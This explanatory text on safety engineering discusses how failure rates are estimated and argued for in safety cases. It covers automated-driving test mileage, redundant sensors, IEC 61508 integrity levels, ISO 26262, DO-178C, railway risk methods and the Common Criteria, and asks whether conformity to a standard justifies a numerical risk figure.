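The simplest way to shorten the test is to count a more frequent event than the harm itself. An emergency braking system may brake for no reason, but this causes a collision only if another car is close behind and its driver cannot react in time. If one false braking in ten happens with a car close behind, and one in five of those drivers cannot avoid a crash, one false braking in fifty leads to a collision. The developer can then accept fifty times as many false brakings as collisions, which shortens an 11.5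 million km test to about 230,000 km. The argument now depends heavily on the one-in-ten and one-in-five figures, and Betschinske and colleagues point out that the method does not account for how confident anyone is in them.

Engineers can use near misses to estimate how often collisions happen by applying extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. They choose a measure of closeness to a collision, such as the time gap to the vehicle ahead, and collect the most dangerous values from a test drive. They then fit an extreme value distribution to these values and extend the curve to the point of contact. Betschinske and colleagues report that Åsljung and colleagues did this with records of everyday driving. The resulting collision estimates were consistent with traffic statistics and needed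 far less driving than a failure-free test, but depended heavily on the choice of measure.

Estimating collision risk from a curve fitted to recorded near misses assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of those near misses, with the same causes. That is plausible for a car that tends to brake slightly late, since it will have many near misses before it hits anything. But a car that occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at all may have no near misses before a collision, and the fitted curve would then give no warning.

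Redundant design can save even more. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the methods behind BMW's first system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks elsewhere. In a deliberately simplified example, a camera, a lidar and a radar each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of the three detect one. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. With a flat prior, the expected chance of a miss is (misses + 1)/(encounters + 2), which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car fails to brake only when at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian. If their misses are independent, the probability of this is

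p1p2 + p1p3 + p2p3 − 2p1p2p3 = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 91,000

The engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many, to reach the same estimate by testing the whole system without looking inside it. The difference grows as the target gets stricter. In another example from the paper, a vehicle partly blocks the lane and the highest tolerable failure probability is 5 in 10 million. Testing the whole system would then take about 2 million trials of a rare situation.

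But 1,000 encounters cannot show that the misses are independent. Suppose that one pedestrian in 10,000 is invisible to both the radar and the lidar. The car would then fail about ten times as often as the calculation predicts, but the test would have a 90 percent chance of including no such pedestrian. It would take about 270,000 encounters to show by counting alone, at 95 percent confidence, that joint misses are rarer than 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Butler and Finelli's objection to redundant software applies to redundant sensors too.

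Werling and colleagues know this, and assume independence only as a first step. They note that radar and lidar can both have difficulty telling stationary objects from the background, and that a slippery road can make both the steering and its backup, the braking, ineffective. Their framework models such shared causes in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which others. Engineers use expert knowledge and additional experiments to decide which links to include, so part of the saving comes from replacing test data with expert judgement. The factor of 100 assumes independence, and a safety case that quotes it should report how much of the saving remains once the model includes the shared causes.

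### Judgements behind a measured number

Before relying on a measured figure, a reviewer can check the judgements it contains:

- Test distribution. Compare how often each condition occurs in the tests and in use. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 simulated demands involve a faulty pressure sensor. For those, the 95 percent limit on the pfd is about 0.03, not 0.0003. If a tenth of real demands are like this, they alone could contribute 0.003 to the overall pfd, three times what the top claim allows. Burton and Herd stress that in an open environment such as a city street, nobody can fully describe the distribution of inputs, so the developer should also recalculate the figure for other plausible ones.
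- Independence. Find out how the developer generated the tests. If the 10,000 demands are small variations on 50 basic scenarios, and the system passes or fails each scenario as a whole, there are really only 50 observations. The upper limit is then about 1 in 17. For redundant parts, ask what could make them fail together.
- Labels. Ask who or what decided that each result was a pass, and how often that decision is wrong. For a simulator, the developer can insert known failures and count how many it reports.
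- Link from the metric to harm. Ask what has to happen between a recorded error and an injury. A camera system that misses a pedestrian in 1 image out of 100 may be harmless if the misses are scattered, because the next image arrives a fraction of a second later. If it misses the same person in a hundred images in a row, the recall can be just as high, but the car may not brake.

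## Follow the chain of argument in an established standard

The developer also claims that the shutdown system conforms to a recognised safety standard. At an industrial plant this is likely to be IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. It covers safety functions that rely on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment, and the process, car, rail and machinery industries have modelled their own standards on it.

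An established standard supplies the chain of argument for why a system is safe enough, so a developer who follows it doesn't have to invent one. Some steps in the chain depend on a number, some on a rule that the standard's committee wrote, and some on somebody's judgement.

| Step | Shutdown system | What carries the step |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Excess pressure bursts the vessel | Judgement |
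| Estimated risk | 0.4 deaths a year with no shutdown system | Number, partly from judgement |
| Tolerable risk | 1 death in 2,500 years | Judgement, within legal limits |
| Required risk reduction | A factor of 1,000, so a pfd of 1 in 1,000 | Number |
| Integrity level | SIL 3 | Rule |
| Prescribed methods | Designs and techniques listed for SIL 3 | Rule |
| Evidence of conformity | A calculated pfd for the hardware, development records for the software | Number for hardware, judgement for software |
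| Independent assessment | An outside assessor reviews the work | Judgement |
| Conclusion | The residual risk is acceptable | Rule |

### From the hazard to a target

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter for engineering students in Norway, describes how process plants usually look for hazards. Specialists in design, operation and maintenance go through the plant's drawings one section at a time. They combine guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with properties such as flow and pressure, and ask what could cause each deviation and what would follow. The method makes it harder to skip something, but whether the list of hazards is complete still depends on the specialists taking part.

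The analysts then estimate how often each hazardous event would happen without the safety function. At the invented plant, four demands a year, each with a 1 in 10 chance of killing an unprotected operator, give 0.4 deaths a year. Figures like these can look like measurements even when they rest partly on judgement. Lundteigen reports that many companies use standard values based on their own experience and expert judgement, while others take failure rates from data handbooks.

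The plant's owner has to decide what risk is tolerable, and the rest of the chain is very sensitive to that decision. The owner chose 1 death in 2,500 years for this hazard. Dividing 0.4 by 1/2,500 gives a required risk reduction of 1,000, so the system may miss at most 1 demand in 1,000. The required factor would have been 400 under HSE's upper limit for workers, 1 in 1,000 a year, and 40,000 under a limit of 1 in 100,000, as in the earlier example of minimum endogenous mortality.

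The owner can also divide the reduction among several protections. A mechanical relief valve that fails at most once in ten demands would supply a factor of 10, leaving a factor of 100 for the shutdown system. Lundteigen gives a fuller example, in which a tank with its existing protections would overpressurise once in 833 years, but the owner tolerates only once in 10,000. Adding a safety function that fails 1 time in 20 lowers the frequency to once in about 16,700 years. Multiplying the factors assumes that no single fault disables two protections.

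### Why the target falls in SIL 3

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each covering a tenfold range:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

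A pfd below 1 in 1,000 requires at least SIL 3. A target of exactly 1 in 1,000 formally belongs to SIL 2, but Lundteigen takes the stricter level when a target falls on the border, which makes the shutdown system SIL 3. A reader who knows only that a function is SIL 3 can infer that its target is below 1 in 1,000, but not where it lies in the tenfold range.

The other limits on tolerable risk would have led to a different SIL for the same plant, since a factor of 400 corresponds to SIL 2 and a factor of 40,000 to SIL 4. Some industries rule out SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic to build and operate a function that reliable, though railway signalling depends on many such functions.

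The choice of column also affects the level. The pfd column is for functions that have to act less than once a year, and the shutdown system acts four times a year. A developer using the other column would start from the tolerable rate of missed shutdowns, which is 4 × 1/1,000 a year, or one in 250 years. That works out at 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which falls in SIL 2. The columns can give different levels because one measures how likely a function is to be out of order when it has to act, and the other measures how often it breaks down. This developer has promised a pfd, and therefore uses the pfd column and the stricter level.

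### Hardware gets a failure rate, software gets a list of methods

From this point the argument differs for hardware and software. Hardware corrodes, wears out and breaks by chance, and engineers can estimate the rate of these random failures from records of similar parts. Software fails because somebody made a mistake in the specification, design or code, and it fails again whenever the same conditions recur.

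For hardware, the developer calculates the pfd. Suppose the valve that stops the process gets stuck once in a million hours on average, and technicians discover this only at the yearly test. The valve is equally likely to stick at any time between two tests, so on average the fault stays hidden for half the interval:

pfd ≈ λτ/2 = 10⁻⁶ × 8,760/2 = 0.0044, or about 1 in 230

Here λ is the rate of hidden dangerous failures per hour and τ is the number of hours between tests. This valve is good enough only for SIL 2. Monthly tests would lower its pfd to about 1 in 2,700, within the SIL 3 band, although the valve would stick just as often.

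But the standard doesn't allow a single valve of this kind in a SIL 3 function, however often technicians test it. Its tables set how many faults each part of a safety function must tolerate. That number depends on how simple and well understood the device is and on what share of its failures are safe or quickly detected. If that share is 62 percent for a simple valve, one valve is enough up to SIL 2, but SIL 3 requires two. A developer who assumes optimistic failure rates will calculate a pfd that is too low. These rules, which Lundteigen compares to brake pads, limit how far such a calculation can simplify the design.

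The standard has an alternative route for devices with a long record in use. This route does not depend on the share of safe failures, but SIL 3 still requires two valves. The developer must also use failure rates from the field and allow for their uncertainty. Lundteigen cites a suggestion by the certification company Exida that the record should cover 30 million hours of operation in at least ten applications, which a thousand devices would take about 3.4 years to accumulate. A new version of the device can make the records obsolete.

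With two valves and yearly tests, the probability that both are stuck at the same time would be about λ²τ²/3, or 1 in 39,000, if their failures were independent. If one failure in ten has a cause that affects both valves, such as a bad batch of seals, the probability rises to about 1 in 2,200. Engineers often use a checklist to choose that fraction, so even the calculated pfd depends partly on judgement. If the sensors and the controller's hardware add another 0.0002, the pfd of all the hardware is about 0.00066, or 1 in 1,500, which meets the target.

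Software has no such calculation. Instead, its SIL determines how strongly each technique is recommended in a set of tables. A technique may be mandatory, highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended, and a developer who leaves out a highly recommended one has to justify this to the assessor. In one table on programming languages and tools, which Lundteigen reproduces in adapted form, certified tools are highly recommended at every level. Systematic checks for error-prone parts of the language have no recommendation at SIL 1 and 2, but are highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4.

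The shutdown system's developer listed static analysis and conformity to the standard as two kinds of support. If the static analysis consisted of exactly these checks, the team had to either do it or explain its absence to conform at SIL 3. A reviewer who credited both would then count the same work twice.

The requirement was about chance, specifically how often the function fails. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) explain in *Software safety* that conformity instead supports a claim about knowledge, namely that the developer has enough confidence that the software implements the function. They argue that someone must then justify why this much confidence matches the required failure rate.

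The standard is meant to make the effect of systematic faults negligible compared with the target. Lundteigen notes that the calculated pfd only partly covers such faults. The shutdown system's figure of 1 in 1,500 includes no allowance for mistakes in the program, because the developer assumes that the prescribed techniques have made them negligible.

### Who checks, and what they look at

The assessor decides whether the developer met the requirements. The process industry has its own version of the standard, IEC 61511, and Lundteigen describes five points at which an assessment can take place there. Only two are mandatory, one before start-up and one at regular intervals during operation. Assessors often come from another company. They check whether the team chose suitable methods, whether the technical solution fits the plant and whether anyone overlooked something.

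Assessors spot-check the main documents, such as the hazard study and the safety requirements, and question the people involved. An assessment typically takes one or two people a few days to prepare and one or two days on site. That is enough time to find a missing test plan or an untrained operator, but an assessor could easily miss a subtle fault in the code. Companies such as Exida and the TÜV organisations also certify individual products. A controller's certificate covers only the controller's development, so the plant's engineers can still program it to trip at the wrong pressure.

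If the assessor is satisfied, the remaining risk counts as acceptable, because the target came from the tolerable risk and the function has met the requirements for that target. Nobody then recalculates the residual risk with the software included.

### Cars: a level without a target frequency

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 for road vehicles, and its levels are called automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs). Developers start with a hazard, such as a loss of braking, and imagine that the vehicle has no safety mechanism against it. They then put the hazard into a class on each of three scales:

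- Severity runs from S1 for light and moderate injuries to S3 for injuries that are likely to kill.
- Exposure runs from E1 to E4, according to how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Situations that make up more than a tenth of driving time are in E4.
- Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99 percent of drivers could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90 percent could.

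A table turns the three classes into a level, and adding up the class numbers gives the same result. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum requires only ordinary quality management. A complete loss of braking is a typical ASIL D hazard, with the highest class on all three scales. Engineers commonly rate the loss of only the rear brakes ASIL C, because most drivers could still stop.

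A rule thus replaces two numerical steps in IEC 61508: setting a tolerable frequency of deaths and dividing the estimated risk by it. The table incorporates the committee's view of what is tolerable, but a developer can't inspect that view there. Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* quotes the standard's definition of an ASIL, which gives its purpose as "avoiding an unreasonable residual risk", but the level contains no figure for that risk.

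Assigning the classes takes judgement. It is hard to know whether 88 or 92 percent of drivers could keep control of a skidding car, but the answer changes the hazard's class and its level. Exposure describes how often the car is in a dangerous situation, though it is easy to misread as how often the component fails.

For random hardware failures, ISO 26262 does suggest rates, such as fewer than one failure in 100 million hours for ASIL D. For software, it again provides tables of recommended techniques. Developers can also meet a higher level with two redundant parts, each built to a lower one. For example, two headlights at ASIL A can together satisfy ASIL B if no single fault can put out both. Under IEC 61508, the developer of two independent protections would multiply their failure probabilities, whereas ISO 26262 has a rule that defines which combinations are acceptable.

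### Aircraft: a strict target and a list of objectives

Aviation authorities set the maximum rate of a failure directly from the severity of its effect on the aircraft. A catastrophic failure, which normally means the loss of the aircraft, may happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. For the next two classes, hazardous and major failures, the limits are about once in 10 million and once in 100,000 hours. The SIL calculation, by contrast, takes into account how much risk a particular function removes.

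The software then receives a level from A to E, according to the worst failure it could contribute to. DO-178C, guidance published in 2011, lists the objectives for each level, such as that the code complies with the low-level requirements. There are 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E, where a failure would not affect safety. The higher levels also require someone other than the author to check more of the work. Developers choose how to meet the objectives and agree a plan with the authority.

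Many engineers describe level A as "10⁻⁹ software", and Habli and colleagues say that it corresponds to this rate. But they also quote the previous edition, DO-178B, according to which developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". The aircraft's safety assessment cannot use a software level as it uses a hardware failure rate. The one-in-a-billion target applies to the catastrophic failure of the aircraft, and no step in the chain measures the software's share of it.

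DO-178C mostly leaves out the reasons for its objectives. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) tried to reconstruct them for one part of the standard, the review of the software's high-level requirements. This review has to show that the high-level requirements correctly represent what the aircraft system needs. Two of the objectives contribute directly: that nothing from the system's requirements is missing, and that every high-level requirement is there for a reason.

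That left five more objectives, such as verifiable requirements. Rushby suggests that some of them increase confidence in the review. For instance, if a requirement is too vague to test, reviewers probably can't tell whether it matches the system's needs either. This reading is plausible, but an outsider had to supply it, and it doesn't quantify the extra confidence.

### Railways: three ways to accept a risk

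A European Union regulation of 2013, the common safety method for risk evaluation and assessment, applies to significant changes to a railway. The company that proposes the change identifies the hazards and sets aside those with a broadly acceptable risk. For each of the others, it may choose among three principles:

- Code of practice. The company controls the hazard by following rules that the railway industry widely recognises.
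- Reference system. The company compares the change with a similar system that has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval.
- Explicit estimate. The company estimates the risk and compares it with a criterion.

The explicit estimate may be qualitative or quantitative. A later amendment added numerical targets for technical failures. If a failure could lead directly to an accident with many deaths, the company need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure happens at most once in a billion operating hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours if the accident would typically affect very few people and kill at least one. An independent assessment body checks how the company applied the method.

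A company designing a new kind of train door might deal with the risk of electric shock by following the usual rules for wiring, and with the risk of trapping passengers by showing that the door closes no harder than an existing one. It might calculate a failure rate only for the risk of the door opening while the train is at full speed. All three risks would count as acceptable, although the first two would have no number attached.

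The railway method makes this unusually clear, because the company has to record which principle it used for each hazard. A reader can therefore see which hazards should have a figure. But nobody can add up the risks from the three hazards. The comparison with the reference system, for example, would have the same form whether that system had trapped one passenger a year or one every twenty years.

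### The 4+1 principles

The standards use such different terms that it can be hard to see what they share. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly reduce them to four principles and a fifth that applies to all the others, hence "4+1". Each of the four covers a different way software can become dangerous, and the paper illustrates most of the four with real failures.

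The first principle is that developers must define safety requirements for whatever the software could contribute to a hazard. Some infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients, registered a single key press as several, so a nurse who entered 10 millilitres an hour could get 100. A requirement about repeated key presses would have drawn attention to this danger, whereas a general requirement that the software be correct would not.

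Under the second, the requirements must keep their original purpose as developers break them down into more detailed ones. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain at Warsaw. Its designers wanted to stop the spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft, from deploying in the air. In simplified terms, the software allowed the reversers to deploy only if there was enough weight on both main landing gears, and the spoilers only if there was enough weight or the wheels were turning fast enough. The aircraft touched down leaning to one side, and its wheels slid on the water. Neither condition was met in time, so the aircraft braked too late, left the runway and hit an embankment, killing two of the 70 people on board. The software had done exactly what its detailed requirements specified.

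The third principle is that the software must satisfy its safety requirements. Investigators thought NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its software shut down the engines too early, and the engineers' tests had not adequately covered brief false signals from the touchdown sensors. The standards treat this principle more thoroughly than the others, though they differ in the evidence they prefer. The DO-178 series, for example, has traditionally emphasised testing.

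The fourth is that developers must find and deal with dangerous behaviour that their own design introduces. In 2005 a Boeing 777 flying from Perth received false readings from a motion sensor that had failed four years earlier. The software had correctly ignored that sensor, but a restart cleared the record of the fault. When the backup also failed, the software went back to the broken sensor. Hawkins and colleagues find that the standards cover this kind of analysis least well, since they mostly leave the search for hazards to the engineers of the overall system.

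The "+1" principle is that confidence in all this should match how much the software contributes to the risk. Integrity levels put this into practice. On the Boeing 777, a single computer system controls the aircraft's movement in every direction and has no backup, so it received the highest level. The Sizewell B nuclear power station has a computerised protection system and a separate hard-wired one. The engineers judged the two independent enough that they could require less of the software.

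A reviewer can use the principles to find gaps in the shutdown system's case. The SIL 3 techniques mainly address the third principle. They give less assurance that the chosen trip pressure is right, or that the program will keep its record of a faulty sensor after a restart. Conformity to the standard also doesn't by itself show that the detailed requirements still serve their purpose. Hawkins and colleagues report that all the standards require developers to trace each detailed requirement back to a higher one, but do less to ensure that developers record why the detailed version is adequate.

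### How much each method reduces the risk

A chain of this kind shows what level the function had to meet, which methods the standard called for, which of them the developer left out, and who checked. With IEC 61508, the reader can also recover the numerical target. None of the chains gives a figure for how much each method reduces the risk.

Going from SIL 2 to SIL 3 cuts the permitted probability of failure on demand by a factor of ten. In one of the tables for hardware design, Lundteigen lists measures, such as project management and documentation of each step, that are mandatory at both levels but must have "medium" effectiveness at SIL 3 instead of "low". In aviation, the step from level B to level A corresponds to a hundredfold reduction in the permitted frequency of failure, and it adds two objectives and more independent checking. A reader of the standards cannot derive the factor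 of ten or a hundred from the extra effort, although the committees may have had good reasons for thinking that these differences in effort are about right.

In *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, a set of proposals for revising the standard, Ladkin (2010) called it disastrous that the standard only required software developers to follow recommendations about methods, when the SILs are supposed to represent rates of dangerous failure. He knew of no reliable figures showing that the methods alone produced highly dependable software. Some companies could show how good their code was, but their results also reflected their culture and long-serving staff.

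He proposed new software levels that developers could demonstrate by testing. The first three would have maximum rates of about one dangerous failure in 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hours. Demonstrating these at 95 percent confidence would take 3,000, 30,000 and 300,000 hours of testing without a failure. For anything more reliable, developers would pass the tests for the third level and also rigorously demonstrate that the program matched its specification.

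The proposal shows how much the present levels depend on trust. Its third level would need 34 years of testing on one machine, or four months on a hundred machines, and would only reach the boundary of today's SIL 1. A committee that accepted only tested rates would therefore have to give up most of the current scale for software, or admit that the higher levels represent confidence in the developers' work.

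*Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), IEC's draft third edition of the software part, keeps the guide to selecting techniques as a binding annex. For the general part of the new edition, IEC lists a clearer distinction between the SIL that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that its components achieve. Systematic capability is a grade from 1 to 4 for confidence that a component is sufficiently free of systematic faults for a given SIL. The distinction should make it harder to mistake a grade for a measured failure rate, but it does not provide a way to convert a grade into a failure rate.

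In a safety case, "SIL 3 software" can mean several things. Graydon distinguishes two requirements, the confidence that a safety claim needs and the confidence that a component needs, from the confidence that the evidence actually provides. An author who writes "the software is SIL 3" should say which of the three they mean.

The shutdown system's safety case could also set out the arithmetic. The top claim allows a pfd of 0.001, and the hardware accounts for 0.00066 of it, so the software may contribute at most 0.00034. The standard gives no software figure to compare with that limit, but the 10,000 simulated demands put the software's pfd below 0.0003 at 95 percent confidence, provided that the simulator is realistic and tests the program that the plant will run. The total is then just within the top claim, although it adds a best estimate for the hardware to an upper limit for the software.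 Claiming a lower software figure because the team worked to SIL 3 would need support from outside the SIL table.

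## Check whether conformity supports the risk figure

An author who assigns the shutdown system's software a failure rate because the team worked to SIL 3 is relying on an inference:

1. The team followed the standard at SIL 3.
2. Software that teams develop in this way fails no more often than the SIL 3 target.
3. Therefore this software fails no more often than the SIL 3 target.

The assessor's report supports the first premise. In *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, Fenton and Neil (1998) wanted assessors to be able to determine compliance objectively. Where assessors can do this, a reviewer can check the premise against the project's records.

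The second premise is much harder to check. It is a claim about how all software built to the standard behaves, but *The Use of Formal Methods* notes that the requirements mostly concern how people develop it. The premise also usually goes unstated. Graydon and Holloway's *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* observes that people often argue implicitly that software is fit for use because it conforms to a standard, although little is known about whether such standards work.

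If the second premise is about every conforming system, a single bad one refutes it. If it is about most of them, the author should say how many, because that proportion limits how certain the conclusion can be. Support for the premise could come from a good explanation of why the prescribed methods are enough, from experiments, or from the record of conforming systems in use.

### The argument inside DO-178C

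Under a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA researchers wrote down the argument that the aircraft software guidance DO-178C leaves implicit. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) describes the result. The researchers used DO-178C's own words wherever possible, avoided guessing at reasons, and finished reconstructing the argument before they judged it. FAA specialists commented on successive versions.

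At level D of DO-178C, the lowest level with any objectives, the top claim is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. This claim rests on the premises that the software's high-level requirements properly reflect what the aircraft's designers asked of it, and that the finished program properly implements those requirements. Because both premises are about correctness rather than safety, the claim follows only if a separate safety process, outside DO-178C, has already put everything that safety needs into the designers' requirements. If those requirements are dangerous, a team that conforms to the standard may still produce dangerous software.

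The warrants were harder to reconstruct. To show that the high-level requirements are satisfactory at level D, developers check that they comply with the designers' requirements, are accurate and consistent, and can each be traced to their origin. Holloway and Graydon found no explanation in DO-178C or its supporting document of why these checks are enough. They had ruled out guessing, so they could only write a warrant asserting that the checks are sufficient for level D. They had to do the same in many other places. DO-178C adds three checks on the same requirements at level C, for example that they are verifiable, again without explaining why level D can do without them.

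The committee behind DO-178C had tried to write a comprehensive rationale. Its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but not on why, and they agreed even less on which objectives belonged at which level. This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer a failure rate from a level. In the reconstruction, everything that level A adds to level B concerns confidence that the software is correct.

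Holloway and Graydon did not try to quantify the argument, because they would have had to invent numbers for how well each method works. They thought the main arguments were generally adequate in the abstract, but concluded that nobody can judge the supporting arguments without the details of a particular project. If they are right, a reviewer can't judge the second premise for the standard as a whole and has to look at what this team did.

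### 121 issues in a security standard

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Its seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs), like SILs, demand more rigour as they rise. In *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, Graydon and Kelly (2013) treated the standard much as a reviewer would treat a safety case.

They began with the claim that users want a certificate to support, that the product "correctly implements countermeasures sufficient to minimise risk to assets". Under it they arranged the standard's objectives, its requirements and the evidence that each requirement calls for. Graydon then went through the argument piece by piece, looking for hidden assumptions, fallacies, vague terms and evidence that ought to be there. He counted useful evidence as missing unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the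 risk and the confidence gained, a test that resembles ALARP. Finally he compared each of his 173 criticisms with the standard's text and discarded 52 that came from his own errors in capturing the argument. That left 121:

| Kind of gap | Issues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate evidence | 60 | Developers need not measure how much of the code their tests exercise |
| Misleading or inadequate explanation | 28 | One objective calls for "exhaustive" tests, but the requirement beneath it does not |
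| Other, mainly vagueness | 33 | The top two levels require a "methodical" search for vulnerabilities, a term the standard leaves undefined |

Some of the missing evidence would matter just as much for safety. The Common Criteria does not require complete evidence that the delivered product was built from the source code the evaluators saw. At the higher levels, the developer must show that the product *could* be generated from that code without further design decisions. At the top two levels, the evaluator checks that the production procedures give the same product, but may overlook subtle differences. The shutdown system's static analysis has the same weakness if nobody can show that the plant runs the analysed version.

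The count of 121 is only a rough guide. One analyst without particular expertise in security did the work over several weeks, and Graydon and Kelly had no objective measure of how serious each issue was. They deliberately left out the companion handbook for evaluators, and experienced evaluators may make up for gaps in the text. Gaps in a standard's argument show that conformity gives less support than it appears to, but they don't show that the certified products are bad.

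*sec-certs* (2023) matched Common Criteria certificates with a public database of vulnerabilities. Products with a higher EAL had about as many known vulnerabilities as others (a rank correlation of −0.02, where −1 would mean that the count always fell as the level rose), but their vulnerabilities were less severe on average (−0.28). Neither correlation isolates the effect of the EAL, because products such as smart cards and operating systems differ in many other ways, and researchers look harder for flaws in some products than in others. Still, the first correlation doesn't support the assumption that a higher EAL means fewer flaws.

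Certification at high levels has missed flaws in individual cases. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how Infineon chips generated cryptographic keys, which affected products including Estonia's identity cards. *SoK* (2026), a review of how Common Criteria evaluations fail, notes that some of these chips were certified at high levels, with evaluators claiming they could resist highly capable attackers.

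### Standards as experiments

Graydon and Holloway argue that relying on a standard without knowing whether it works is an experiment in which developers build software and find out later whether it is safe. The experiment is unplanned unless somebody collects the right data. In 2014 they held a workshop on how to plan it.

The first difficulty was defining what it means for a standard to "work". It might limit the uncertainty in a claim about safety, prevent particular known mistakes, make developers more competent, or give certifiers the leverage to demand a better design. Only limiting the uncertainty would directly support a failure figure, so a standard could do a lot of good without justifying the second premise.

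McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, considered it infeasible to link standards to accident rates, and proposed testing whether higher integrity levels reduce uncertainty more than lower ones. Experts could first judge this on paper. Researchers could then run trials, perhaps with students, and finally use company data. He suspected that some standards, such as the railway software standard EN 50128, would fail. Holloway and Johnson (2014), in *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence*, sketched studies of a different question, whether standards that set goals need more competent regulators than standards that prescribe methods.

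*The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014), which concerns the previous edition of the aircraft guidance, proposes a more direct experiment. One team would take existing open-source software, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, and verify it to level D. A second team would verify it to level C and then do the extra work for B and A. Counting the defects found at each stage would show what the additional effort achieves. Daniels could cite little evidence, and it was discouraging. Andy German had published results of static analysis on software for the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft, and reported no significant difference in anomaly rates between levels A and B.

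Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, doubt that counting faults can settle the matter, because assessors do not expect to find any in critical software by the time they examine it. In their theory, more assurance raises the probability that the software contains no fault that could cause a serious failure. Fault-free software never fails in that way, so the average pfd over a class of programs is:

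pfd = (proportion with faults) × (average pfd of those with faults)

The shutdown system's software may contribute at most 0.00034 to the pfd. If 99 in 100 programs built to SIL 3 were free of faults that could make them fail on demand, the average across all of them would stay within this limit as long as the faulty ones failed no more than about once in 30 demands. If only 90 in 100 were fault-free, the faulty ones could fail no more than about once in 300 demands.

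This makes the second premise testable. Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives might ever fail because of the flaws those objectives address. They also suggest counting how many such systems have never failed in use. They acknowledge weaknesses in both methods. The certifiers' answers would be expert judgements, and a system that has never failed may still contain a fault.

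To test this properly, researchers would want to know which edition and level of a standard the developers of many systems followed, how long those systems had run, and every failure and defect found. Companies hold most of this information and may fear that competitors or claimants would use it against them. Their records are also hard to compare, since one firm may log every defect and another only those found after the first round of testing. The most serious failures are too rare to count easily, and experienced engineers have little time to take part in experiments. Graydon and Holloway suggested that a trusted intermediary could anonymise company data and pass it to researchers.

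Data remain a problem even in an industry with formal reporting. Idaho National Laboratory is studying the reliability of digital control systems for the US nuclear regulator, using an industry database and plant operators' event reports. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, still find the systems' reliability hard to quantify, partly because there is little operating experience and people classify failures inconsistently.

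### The service record

The best support for the second premise is that systems built to these standards have a good safety record. By 2014 more than 22,000 certified jet airliners were in service, and Daniels knew of no aircraft destroyed in passenger service in an accident that investigators had attributed to software failure. He called this "a comforting and surprising result", since nobody could explain it with data.

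Industrial controllers also have a good record. EPRI (2022), the research institute of the electric power industry, reviewed field data covering more than 2 billion hours for SIL-certified controllers and found no case in which a software fault in the controller's own platform had disabled several units together. If each controller faced only four demands a year, as few as the one at the invented plant, they handled about 900,000 demands in total. That would put the platform's pfd from this cause below about 1 in 300,000 at 95 percent confidence, provided that users reported every failure. This is far better than SIL 3 requires, but it doesn't cover the program that the plant's engineers wrote to run on the platform. It is also an average, so a product that few plants use could still be poor.

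Standards may also help in ways that are hard to measure. They pass on lessons from earlier failures to people who did not experience them and can keep out firms that lack the necessary skills. An outside assessor who can withhold approval gives developers a reason to be careful, and can press them to change a design. Several participants at the 2014 workshop thought the best teams would build acceptably safe software without a standard, which would mean that standards mostly benefit other teams.

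Critics also can't point to an alternative with better evidence behind it. A developer could write a new safety case for each system, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work either. An individual safety case also gets far less scrutiny than an international standard. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found its safety case worthless. Daniels adds that as long as nobody knows why DO-178B works, a company that drops an apparently useless objective to save money might drop the one that matters.

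All this is a good reason to require conformity, but a weaker reason to base a risk figure on it, especially for a system unlike those in the record.

### What the record leaves out

The safety record depends on what counts as a software failure. In 2015, Rushby also knew of no serious aircraft incident traced to faulty software, but he noted that some had been traced to faulty requirements for systems implemented in software. DO-178C does not cover those requirements, but errors in them can also endanger passengers.

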